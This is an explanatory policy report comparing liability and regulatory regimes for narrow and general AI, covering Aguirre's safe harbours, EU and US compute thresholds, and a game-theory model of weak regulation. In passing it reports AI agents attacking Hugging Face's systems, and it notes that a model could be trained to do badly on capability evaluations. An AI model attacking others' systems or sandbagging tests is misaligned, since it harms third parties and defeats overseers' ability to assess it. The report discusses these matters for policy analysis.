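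The worst accidents are likely to come from general systems because they can do many kinds of tasks. A chess program cannot break into a company's computers however well it plays, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not limited to one task. Wang and colleagues also associate catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, with general-purpose AI rather than narrow systems.

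But some narrow systems are dangerous too. Boine and Rolnick describe researchers who made a drug-discovery model search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. They discuss the model alongside general-purpose systems, but a tool that designs molecules is narrow by most definitions. Gibson made an exception for autonomous weapons, and another for criminals who use AI for fake videos, cyberattacks or mass misinformation. He put the criminals under narrow AI, although he worried largely that they might obtain large language models without safety training. Generality is therefore a useful warning sign, but a regulator that considered only generality would miss some serious dangers.

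### What light rules for narrow tools would preserve

Businesses and the public already benefit from many narrow systems. American Action Forum's *Understanding Calls for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed to programs that translate languages, predict the weather and spot tumours. The forum, a free-market American think tank, urged governments to hold back on regulating narrow AI. It warned that early rules would drive away investment and that a single framework would not suit industries with different problems. It also considered general AI a distant prospect, which is a much weaker reason for restraint now than in 2019.

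Lighter rules for narrow AI could also protect competition. A company with 12 employees and $2 million in annual revenue might make a program that recognises crop diseases in photographs. A yearly audit to check whether the program could help someone build a weapon might cost $500,000, a quarter of the company's revenue. The audit would find nothing, so the public would lose almost nothing if the law exempted the company. Exemptions would also help companies such as specialised translation services, which compete with general chatbots for customers.

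Under this argument, the maker of a tumour detector would still have to show that the program finds tumours. Separate rules would protect competition among narrow tools, but they would do little to help a new company challenge OpenAI or Google in general models. Many small companies build their products on those models, so they would still depend on the few developers that supply them.

### Narrow systems already hurt people

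American judges have used a program called COMPAS for years to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It is little more than a statistical formula with five or six variables, and its maker did not describe it as AI. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Boine and Rolnick explain that the program wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

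Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that automated systems are also widely used in hiring and credit, despite similar concerns. Boine and Rolnick describe an Amazon hiring program that rejected CVs containing the word "woman", and police who arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition program wrongly identified her. Each of these programs did one job and could seriously harm the person it misjudged.

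Part of the harm came from how people used the programs. A COMPAS score describes how often people with similar records reoffend, but some judges took it as a scientific prediction about the person in front of them. American Action Forum reports that Kentucky judges who were given software to guide bail decisions changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. In both cases, the software's effect depended partly on the judges.

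Several American states have responded with rules for specific uses of AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and Illinois has a law on AI in hiring. Such rules are hard to write. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. If the rules are too strict, employers and courts may go back to relying on people, who have biases of their own. These are good reasons to write the rules carefully, but they do not justify exempting narrow systems.

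### The same loan from two kinds of model

A bank can assess borrowers with a simple statistical program or a language model it has adapted for the purpose. If either one unfairly rejects an applicant, she loses the same loan. Critics of separate rules conclude that the bank should follow the same rule in both cases.

Different rules would also give the bank a reason to choose whichever software is less strictly regulated. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules applied to plants altered with one laboratory technique, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky. If strict rules covered only general models, the bank could switch to a narrow program that treated applicants worse. Switching would not exempt it from a rule against unfair lending decisions.

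A general model that does only one job is also hard to classify. Suppose an insurer adapts a language model to sort claims, and customers see only a claims form. The system is narrow if judged by what customers can do with it. Wang and colleagues would still call the model general, because extra training for one task does not remove its earlier, broad abilities. Treating the system as narrow in law may overlook what the model could do for someone who bypassed the form, while treating it as general may subject an office tool to rules meant for the most powerful AI.

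The law could avoid the choice by giving each company its own duties. The developer would be responsible for the underlying model and the insurer for how it handles claims. But if a customer is harmed, it may be hard to decide which company is to blame. Under American product liability law, a parts supplier is generally liable only if the part is defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the product. This rule works for a tyre, which remains a separate part of the car, but once the insurer has retrained the model, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's work from the insurer's. Wang and colleagues expect courts to need long and expensive investigations of who changed what.

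### How weak rules on one company can backfire

A government that regulated only by use might place every duty on the company that adapts a model for a particular job. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that this can make the product less safe than having no rule at all. Their model has two companies. The generalist builds a general-purpose model, and the specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals. They act in a fixed order:

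1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue from the product.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model, adding more safety if it wishes or if the rule requires it.

Either company can withdraw, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version of the game, customers pay more for a safer product, and each improvement in safety costs more than the last. If the generalist brings safety to *g* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the product earns *s*. The generalist pays *g*² and the specialist pays (*s* − *g*)². If they divide the revenue equally, the generalist's profit is *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

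Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

If the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The generalist can now contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to obey the law. The specialist pays 0.16 to reach 0.4 and receives 0.2, which is still better than withdrawing. The generalist receives 0.2 at no cost, slightly more than it earned before. Without the rule, a generalist that contributed nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

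The table compares four possible rules, using the same costs and an equal division of revenue.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with no profit.

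The outcomes in the table are best when rules apply to both companies. Each company would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. The law binds both to invest more, much as an enforceable contract would bind two developers tempted to rush.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will lower safety in every game of this simple kind if both companies receive part of the revenue. They also found the same effect under three bargaining methods in computer simulations where the companies chose performance as well as safety. The results describe a mathematical model and use no data from real companies.

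The result assumes that safety is a single number, that either company can supply it, that both companies obey the rule, and that the generalist can predict how the specialist will respond. A specialist that serves hospitals can check medical answers, so a generalist might well leave that work to it. But the specialist may be unable to remove a model's hidden ability to help someone make a weapon, in which case a rule on the specialist would be useless for a different reason.

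For a weak rule to backfire, the generalist must also be willing to invest in safety without one. In the simplest version of the model, it invests because customers pay for safety. If most of the victims would be outsiders, as in an epidemic, customers may pay little to prevent the harm and the generalist may do nothing about it. A weak rule then cannot reduce the generalist's effort. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about ordinary product faults than about catastrophes.

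### Separate regimes or extra duties?

A law with fully separate regimes would classify each system as narrow or general and apply a different set of rules to each class. The alternative is to apply the same rules to every system put to a given use, and to give developers of general models further duties.

Most of the arguments for treating general AI differently support the alternative. Nobody can list a general model's uses in advance, so someone has to test and secure it before those uses are known. Its flaws spread to many products, so the developer should repair the flaws that only it can repair. It is still just as important for a hospital to check its own software. The backfiring model also supports duties for both companies. In the table, safety reaches 0.75 with a rule for the generalist alone and 1 with rules for both.

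The danger of a catastrophe is the best reason for some rules that apply only to general models. Even Wang and colleagues, who prefer rules based on how AI is used, would allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort. They would require that rules based on use be impractical for the danger in question, that the danger be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and that the rule's benefits exceed its costs. They give catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI as an example and compare it with nuclear safety, where rules made after an accident would come too late. Curl and Rozenshtein add that rules aimed further up the supply chain are blunter, which is a reason to limit the developer's extra duties to dangers that later companies cannot control.

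Only the argument about benefits and competition supports lighter treatment for narrow AI. It justifies exempting the crop-disease company from an audit for dangers its program does not have, but not exempting a lender from the rules on discrimination. A program that can design poisons may need special rules even though it is narrow.

The same distinction applies to liability. A safe harbour like Aguirre's is consistent with these arguments if it protects developers of narrow systems only from the stricter liability meant for general systems. It would go too far if it also protected a company that carelessly skipped tests of its tumour detector.

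## How would a liability safe harbour for narrow AI work?

Under Anthony Aguirre's proposal, companies that build or run a highly intelligent, autonomous and general AI system would pay for the harm it does, even if they had been careful. Makers of other systems would stay under ordinary negligence law. The difference would give a company a financial reason to build something more limited, as long as it had enough money to lose. The incentive weakens for disasters that would bankrupt any developer, and Aguirre wants regulation to address those.

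### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, judges an AI system by three properties. Autonomy is its independence of action, generality is the breadth of its tasks, and intelligence is its competence at cognitive work. The appendices to Keep the Future Human explain when a system counts as strong in each:

- It is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
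- It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, does tasks that its developer did not train it for, and can learn new ones.
- It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

By these definitions, a self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold is intelligent, but neither is general. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is general but not autonomous or intelligent enough.

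Aguirre worries more about the combination of generality, autonomy and intelligence than about any one of them. A narrow program can give surprising answers, but a general system can also surprise people with the kinds of things it does. GPT-4, for example, developed abilities its trainers had not intended. A person who has to approve each step can catch some of these surprises. An autonomous system removes that check, and a more intelligent one can do more damage before anybody notices. When he wrote, Aguirre thought only humans were strong in all three properties, and he expected a machine that matched them to replace people wholesale and escape their control.

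### Who pays when nobody was careless

Aguirre proposes that the law treat creating and operating such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that already exists in American law. If a company blasts rock with dynamite and the rubble hits a neighbour, the company must pay damages even if it took every reasonable precaution. Aguirre points to similar rules for transporting explosives, petrol and radioactive waste.

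Under negligence law, by contrast, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this test is too narrow for advanced AI. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether the developer should have built the model at all.

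Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the whole loss from any of the companies responsible. Suppose one company built an agent, another runs it on its servers, and the agent causes a loss of $30 million. The victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. Aguirre wants this rule because many companies may contribute to a system, and an outsider can rarely tell which of them was at fault. End users would not be liable.

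Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

Weil, a law professor, thinks courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI without a new statute. Ramakrishnan doubts this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, and an influential restatement of American tort law excludes any activity in common use from that category. As more companies develop powerful models, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. Aguirre asks for legislation, which would avoid this problem.

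### Five safe harbours

A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system fits one of five descriptions:

- **Small:** the computation used to train and run it stays below a threshold at least ten times lower than the legal caps that Aguirre proposes.
- **Weak:** it performs roughly below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks, for which the developer specifically designed and trained it.
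- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Guaranteed:** the developer can prove that it is safe and controllable, or a risk analysis shows a negligible level of expected harm.

To use the first safe harbour, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of computation. For the others, it must write a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the description. A government agency or an auditor it has accredited must approve the safety case.

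A developer in a safe harbour could still be held liable for negligence and would still have to follow existing safety rules, such as those for self-driving cars.

### Duties before training and release

Alongside liability, Aguirre proposes a licensing system with five risk tiers, which he numbers RT-0 to RT-4.

| Tier | Type of system | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
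| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Obtain approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and controls such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
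| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in the last tier would last until countries agreed to lift the cap. In March 2025, when Aguirre published the essay, no known model had used 10²⁷ FLOP in training. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The threshold for the small-system safe harbour could be at most a tenth of the caps, or 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in operation.

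Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but his list of safe harbours has no matching exception. The maker of a program that designs poisons could therefore face extra licensing duties and still escape strict liability.

He would start with liability because developers are already liable for some harm, so a statute could raise the standard without waiting for detailed technical rules. Regulation takes longer. For example, the European Union needed about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into effect. He suggests that once regulation exists, complying with it could become the safe harbour.

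### Three systems under the proposal

A protein-structure predictor like AlphaFold would easily qualify for the safe harbour because it does one kind of task and a scientist decides what to do with the answer. AlphaFold also used roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in training, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, so its developer could claim the safe harbour for small systems with a simple estimate of training computation. If a wrong prediction contributed to a harmful drug, an injured patient would have to prove that the developer had been careless. The program would fall into RT-1 because it is strong in intelligence.

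A customer-service assistant is a harder case. Suppose a retailer adapts a leading language model to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The assistant's task is narrow, but Aguirre includes the computation used to train the original model in the assistant's total. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the assistant exceeds the limit for the first safe harbour, however little training the retailer added. Switching to a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers would not help, because he counts the larger model's computation there too.

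The retailer could argue that its assistant is passive. This argument would work if the assistant can only answer questions and would be hard to turn into an agent, but not if a small change would let it issue refunds and order stock on its own. If experienced staff still handle complaints better, the retailer could also argue that the assistant is weak. The simplest solution would be to build on a model that was small from the start. If the assistant is strong in both generality and intelligence, it belongs in RT-2, and the national authority would have to approve a safety case and independent audits.

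Strict liability would apply to an autonomous general agent, such as one that can write software, hire contractors and move money at an expert level for days without supervision. The agent could realistically qualify only for the safe harbour for guaranteed systems. It would belong in RT-3, or in RT-4 if it exceeded a computation cap. If it broke into another company's computers, the victim would have to prove that the agent caused the damage, but not that its developer was careless. The rule covers creating a system as well as operating it, so it could also apply to accidents during testing. Hugging Face might have been able to use the rule after OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026, if a court found that those agents were strong in all three properties.

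### When the rule changes a developer's choice

In the "Engineering the future" section of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes what he wants developers to build instead. His examples of the least problematic systems include an automated auction bidder, a small language model and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Companies could also combine several limited systems under human oversight.

An example with invented numbers shows how liability could push a developer in that direction. The developer can sell a fully autonomous agent or a limited version that needs a person's approval for every important action. The limited version qualifies as passive. Victims prove negligence after one accident in five.

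| | Autonomous agent | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before liability | $900 million | $700 million |
| Chance of a serious accident | 5% | 1% |
| Damage in an accident | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected damage | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected profit under negligence law | $800 million | $690 million |
| Expected profit under Aguirre's rule | $400 million | $690 million |

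Under negligence law, the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, so it builds the autonomous agent. Under Aguirre's rule, it would have to pay for all the damage the agent did, so the limited version would be more profitable. The company could also try to make the agent safe enough for the fifth safe harbour, and it would keep the agent if this removed nearly all the risk and cost less than $210 million. Aguirre would accept this, since he wants developers to avoid such systems only until they can make them trustworthy and controllable.

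Most of the incentive comes from strict liability for the agent. If the limited version were also under strict liability, it would still earn $650 million, far more than the agent. The safe harbour adds $40 million. But it gives the company less reason to improve the limited version, because halving that version's accident risk would save $25 million under strict liability and only $5 million under negligence law. The safe harbour is easier to justify as a way to spare makers of low-risk tools the cost of insurance and lawyers.

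### Hadfield's safe harbour for good controls

Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Brundage, uses the term "safe harbour" differently. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, she described protection that companies earn by putting agreed controls in place. A company could then say, "We've done what's in the safe harbour. We're protected for now." The required controls would change as people learned more about the risks.

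Hadfield's approach rewards a company for managing a system well. The retailer might qualify by capping refunds, keeping records of conversations and passing complaints to a person, and the size of the underlying model would not decide whether it did. Aguirre's proposal mostly rewards a company for building a less powerful system, and the retailer's controls would help only if they made the assistant passive or supported a guarantee of safety.

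Hadfield also warned that a list of the areas where AI needs regulation is "not going to be stable", because general-purpose systems will enter every area. She was criticising lists of regulated uses, not exemptions for narrow systems, but her reasoning is also relevant to a general model that a company presents as narrow. The retailer's assistant might answer delivery questions in the spring and assess applications for store credit by the autumn, so the original safety case would no longer describe what it does. A protein predictor is much less likely to change in this way.

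Weil's argument about best practice is a problem for Hadfield's approach. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could use every recommended safeguard and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. A developer that had to pay for the damage regardless might delay the release. A safe harbour for using approved controls therefore makes more sense for the retailer's assistant than for an autonomous general agent. Aguirre's proposal will have the same weakness if compliance with regulation later becomes a safe harbour, as he suggests.

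### Damage larger than the company

If the company in the invented example is worth only $2 billion, bankruptcy limits the agent's expected cost under the strict rule to $100 million instead of $500 million. The agent then earns $800 million and the limited version $696 million, so the company still builds the agent. With these numbers, the rule changes the company's choice only if it has more than about $4.2 billion to lose.

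Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, argues that strict liability can even produce less care than negligence law. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, an accident would bankrupt the developer either way, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would let it keep its assets.

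This is a serious objection because it applies to the largest disasters, which are Aguirre's main concern. The personal penalties he proposes for executives partly answer it. An executive who could lose her savings or go to prison has a reason to be careful even when the company has nothing more to lose. The penalties apply only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so they restore some of the reward for care that Ramakrishnan wants, but they would not apply to an executive who made an ordinary mistake.

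Weil would add punitive damages after near misses. If a system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for having created the larger risk. This works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

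### Refused insurance and uncertain causes

Insurers may refuse to cover general models. According to Ramakrishnan, people can misuse and modify these models in so many ways that the risks are hard for developers to foresee, and therefore hard to insure. Weil expects insurers to need better ways to evaluate models before they can set premiums. Aguirre would welcome a refusal if it stopped companies from building dangerous agents. But the richest developers could bear the risk themselves while smaller ones dropped out, which would strengthen the companies that already lead the market.

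Even under strict liability, a victim must still prove what caused the harm. Joint liability helps when the victim knows which agent did the damage but not which company was to blame. It helps much less if a criminal made a pathogen with advice from three chatbots and a textbook. Weil adds that some harms, such as AI interference in an election, give nobody a right to sue.

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. A developer that had to pay for every overdose might train its model to refuse questions about safe doses of medicine, although the answers help most people who ask. Aguirre's safe harbours remove much of this problem, because a chatbot that only gives information can qualify as passive. The objection is stronger for autonomous agents that do valuable work, such as defending hospitals against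 hackers.

### Calling a general system narrow

A developer could try to get a safe harbour by describing a general agent as a narrow tool. Aguirre's proposal partly guards against this by requiring an agency or accredited auditor to approve the description, and by not counting a system as passive if a modest change would make it autonomous. For models that anyone can download, regulators would assume that users will remove any safeguards they can.

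He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate. Improving one tends to improve the others, and a highly general and intelligent model may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests, among other things, deliberately training models to be poor at planning and building systems that avoid questions about what to do.

The approval process has two weaknesses. Aguirre wants groups of companies to develop the definitions with non-profits and government agencies, so developers would help write the test that decides their own liability. Developers may also prefer not to find out what their models can do. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, a company that claims its model is passive has little reason to test whether a simple program could make the model act alone, so the auditor would have to run that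 test.

### Acting before the harm

A lawsuit normally comes after the damage, and Aguirre notes that it can take years and end in a payment too small to matter to a large company. Court orders could stop some dangerous projects earlier, but somebody would first have to learn about the project and convince a judge. Aguirre therefore concludes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks, and compares AI with aviation and medicines, which have their own regulators.

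Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation in advance, but would keep negligence law for lawsuits. Weil is more sceptical of detailed safety rules, since regulators do not know which ones would make advanced AI safe. He considers liability the best tool for most of the problem, but accepts that approval before release may be needed if near misses turn out to be rare. The first serious accident with an autonomous general agent could be a catastrophe, and only duties that apply before training and release could prevent it.

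## Where would the line between narrow and general systems be drawn?

Existing laws mostly classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them and a short description of what makes a model general. Computation is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to how general or dangerous a model is, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. For example, a model that designs viruses can fall well below the thresholds for the strictest rules.

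### Five things a regulator could measure

| Test | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, or anyone with records of its chips | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Measured capability | Success at chosen tasks | Evaluators with full access to the model | Pick easy tests, or train the model to do badly on them |
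| Breadth | The range of tasks a model can do | Anyone who can try the model on new tasks | Sell a general model as a single-purpose product |
| Autonomy | How much a system does without supervision | Evaluators who can connect it to tools | Leave customers to add the tools |
| Size of the developer | Revenue or spending | Accountants and tax authorities | Develop the model in a separate company with few sales |

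Suppose a developer rents 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The company that rents out the chips could do the same calculation, and no other technical test can be applied so early.

Capability is closer to what worries regulators, but evaluators can measure it only once a model exists. The result also depends on their skill, because a model that fails a biology test may pass with better instructions. Testing methods are still immature. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, criticises OpenAI's proposed federal rules for setting out the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds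 or the bodies that would carry out assessments.

Breadth comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "general", but there is no agreed way to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. A definition can easily separate a chess program from a chatbot, but it works less well for a model trained on the genomes of thousands of species, which may be able to design proteins, predict diseases and identify bacteria.

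A system's autonomy depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself, so the same language model can answer questions in a chat window or run a company's accounts. Lawmakers use the developer's size to spare small companies the cost of compliance, and it has nothing to do with how general a system is.

### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The high-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring and lending, and include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. They apply equally to a simple scoring program and a chatbot that does the same job,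 so the Act has no safe harbour for narrow AI.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use both training computation and breadth of ability to decide which models are general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes about that much computation. The Commission's experts looked at eight models near this size before choosing the figure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, so the threshold rose tenfold within months. PYMNTS reports that a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because its abilities are too narrow.

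The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning that its failures could do serious harm across the Union. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue to the Commission that its model does not belong in this class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of "the most advanced models". Technology's Legal Edge observes that this standard leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

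The two sets of duties now have different timetables. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on that second date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendment does not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

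For 16 months, therefore, an employer that rejects applicants with a crude scoring program has no high-risk duties under the Act, while the Commission can already fine the developer of a language model. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to the employer. The high-risk duties were delayed because of a lack of preparation, not because narrow systems were found to be safe.

### The same line in three American states

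California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all concern "frontier models", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls their threshold definitions materially identical. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes by the developer. A model that could only forecast the weather would fall outside the law even if its training took ten times that many operations.

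A developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting companies under common control, so it cannot avoid the stricter rules by moving its models into a subsidiary. It has to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A smaller company above the computation line has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but does not need such a plan.

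| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

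The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at the state's universities. All three laws mainly govern what developers disclose, and none requires them to get permission before a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed and that states had passed more modest ones close to existing industry practice.

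These laws treat autonomy as a kind of danger, not as a threshold for coverage. They define catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But they don't cover a highly autonomous model trained with 10²⁵ operations, however much damage it could do.

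### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going beyond disclosure. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how American regulators certify aircraft. Anthropic had supported all three state laws, but he now thought transparency was not enough.

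Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, would apply the duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary later, because dangerous models may need less computation.

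Anthropic's proposal sets a computation threshold ten times lower than the state laws do, but it would leave out some companies that those laws cover. A startup with no sales that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has only the lighter duties in California, while the proposal would require it to accept full testing. If it trained the same model on a research budget of $400 million a year, it would have the same duties in California but none under the proposal.

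On the day the essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The spending test weakens that accusation because it would exempt small rivals, but it would also miss a dangerous model trained by a small company once the cost has fallen far enough. Unlike Aguirre, Anthropic would not let compliance with regulation shield a company from liability under state law.

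Congress has considered other ways to draw the line. Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a class of "very large" frontier developers. Licensed outside bodies would assess these developers' safety arrangements. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its capability, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Warner's bill would give the federal government access for testing but no power to stop a release. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in late November that none of the federal proposals had become law.

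### How a fixed threshold wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / *f*ᵗ after *t* years. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *f* years, which is about 2.1 years if *f* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *f* is 6.

| Years later | Computation needed at threefold a year | Computation needed at sixfold a year |
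|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

After four years at the faster rate, a developer could reproduce a former frontier capability with less computation than the Commission's guidelines require for a model to count as general-purpose.

It is uncertain how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this computation halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, at which a tenfold fall would take 1.7 years.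 Ho and colleagues measured performance by how well models predict text. The computation needed to plan a cyberattack may fall at a different rate, which nobody seems to have measured well.

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each question. A threshold that covers only training does not count this extra computation, which is one reason Aguirre's highest tier also limits how fast a system runs.

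The largest developers use more computation each year, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their day. Legislators could raise the threshold to exclude them, but that would also exclude models as capable as those that worry legislators now. Lowering the threshold to keep up with gains in efficiency would mean regulating hundreds more models.

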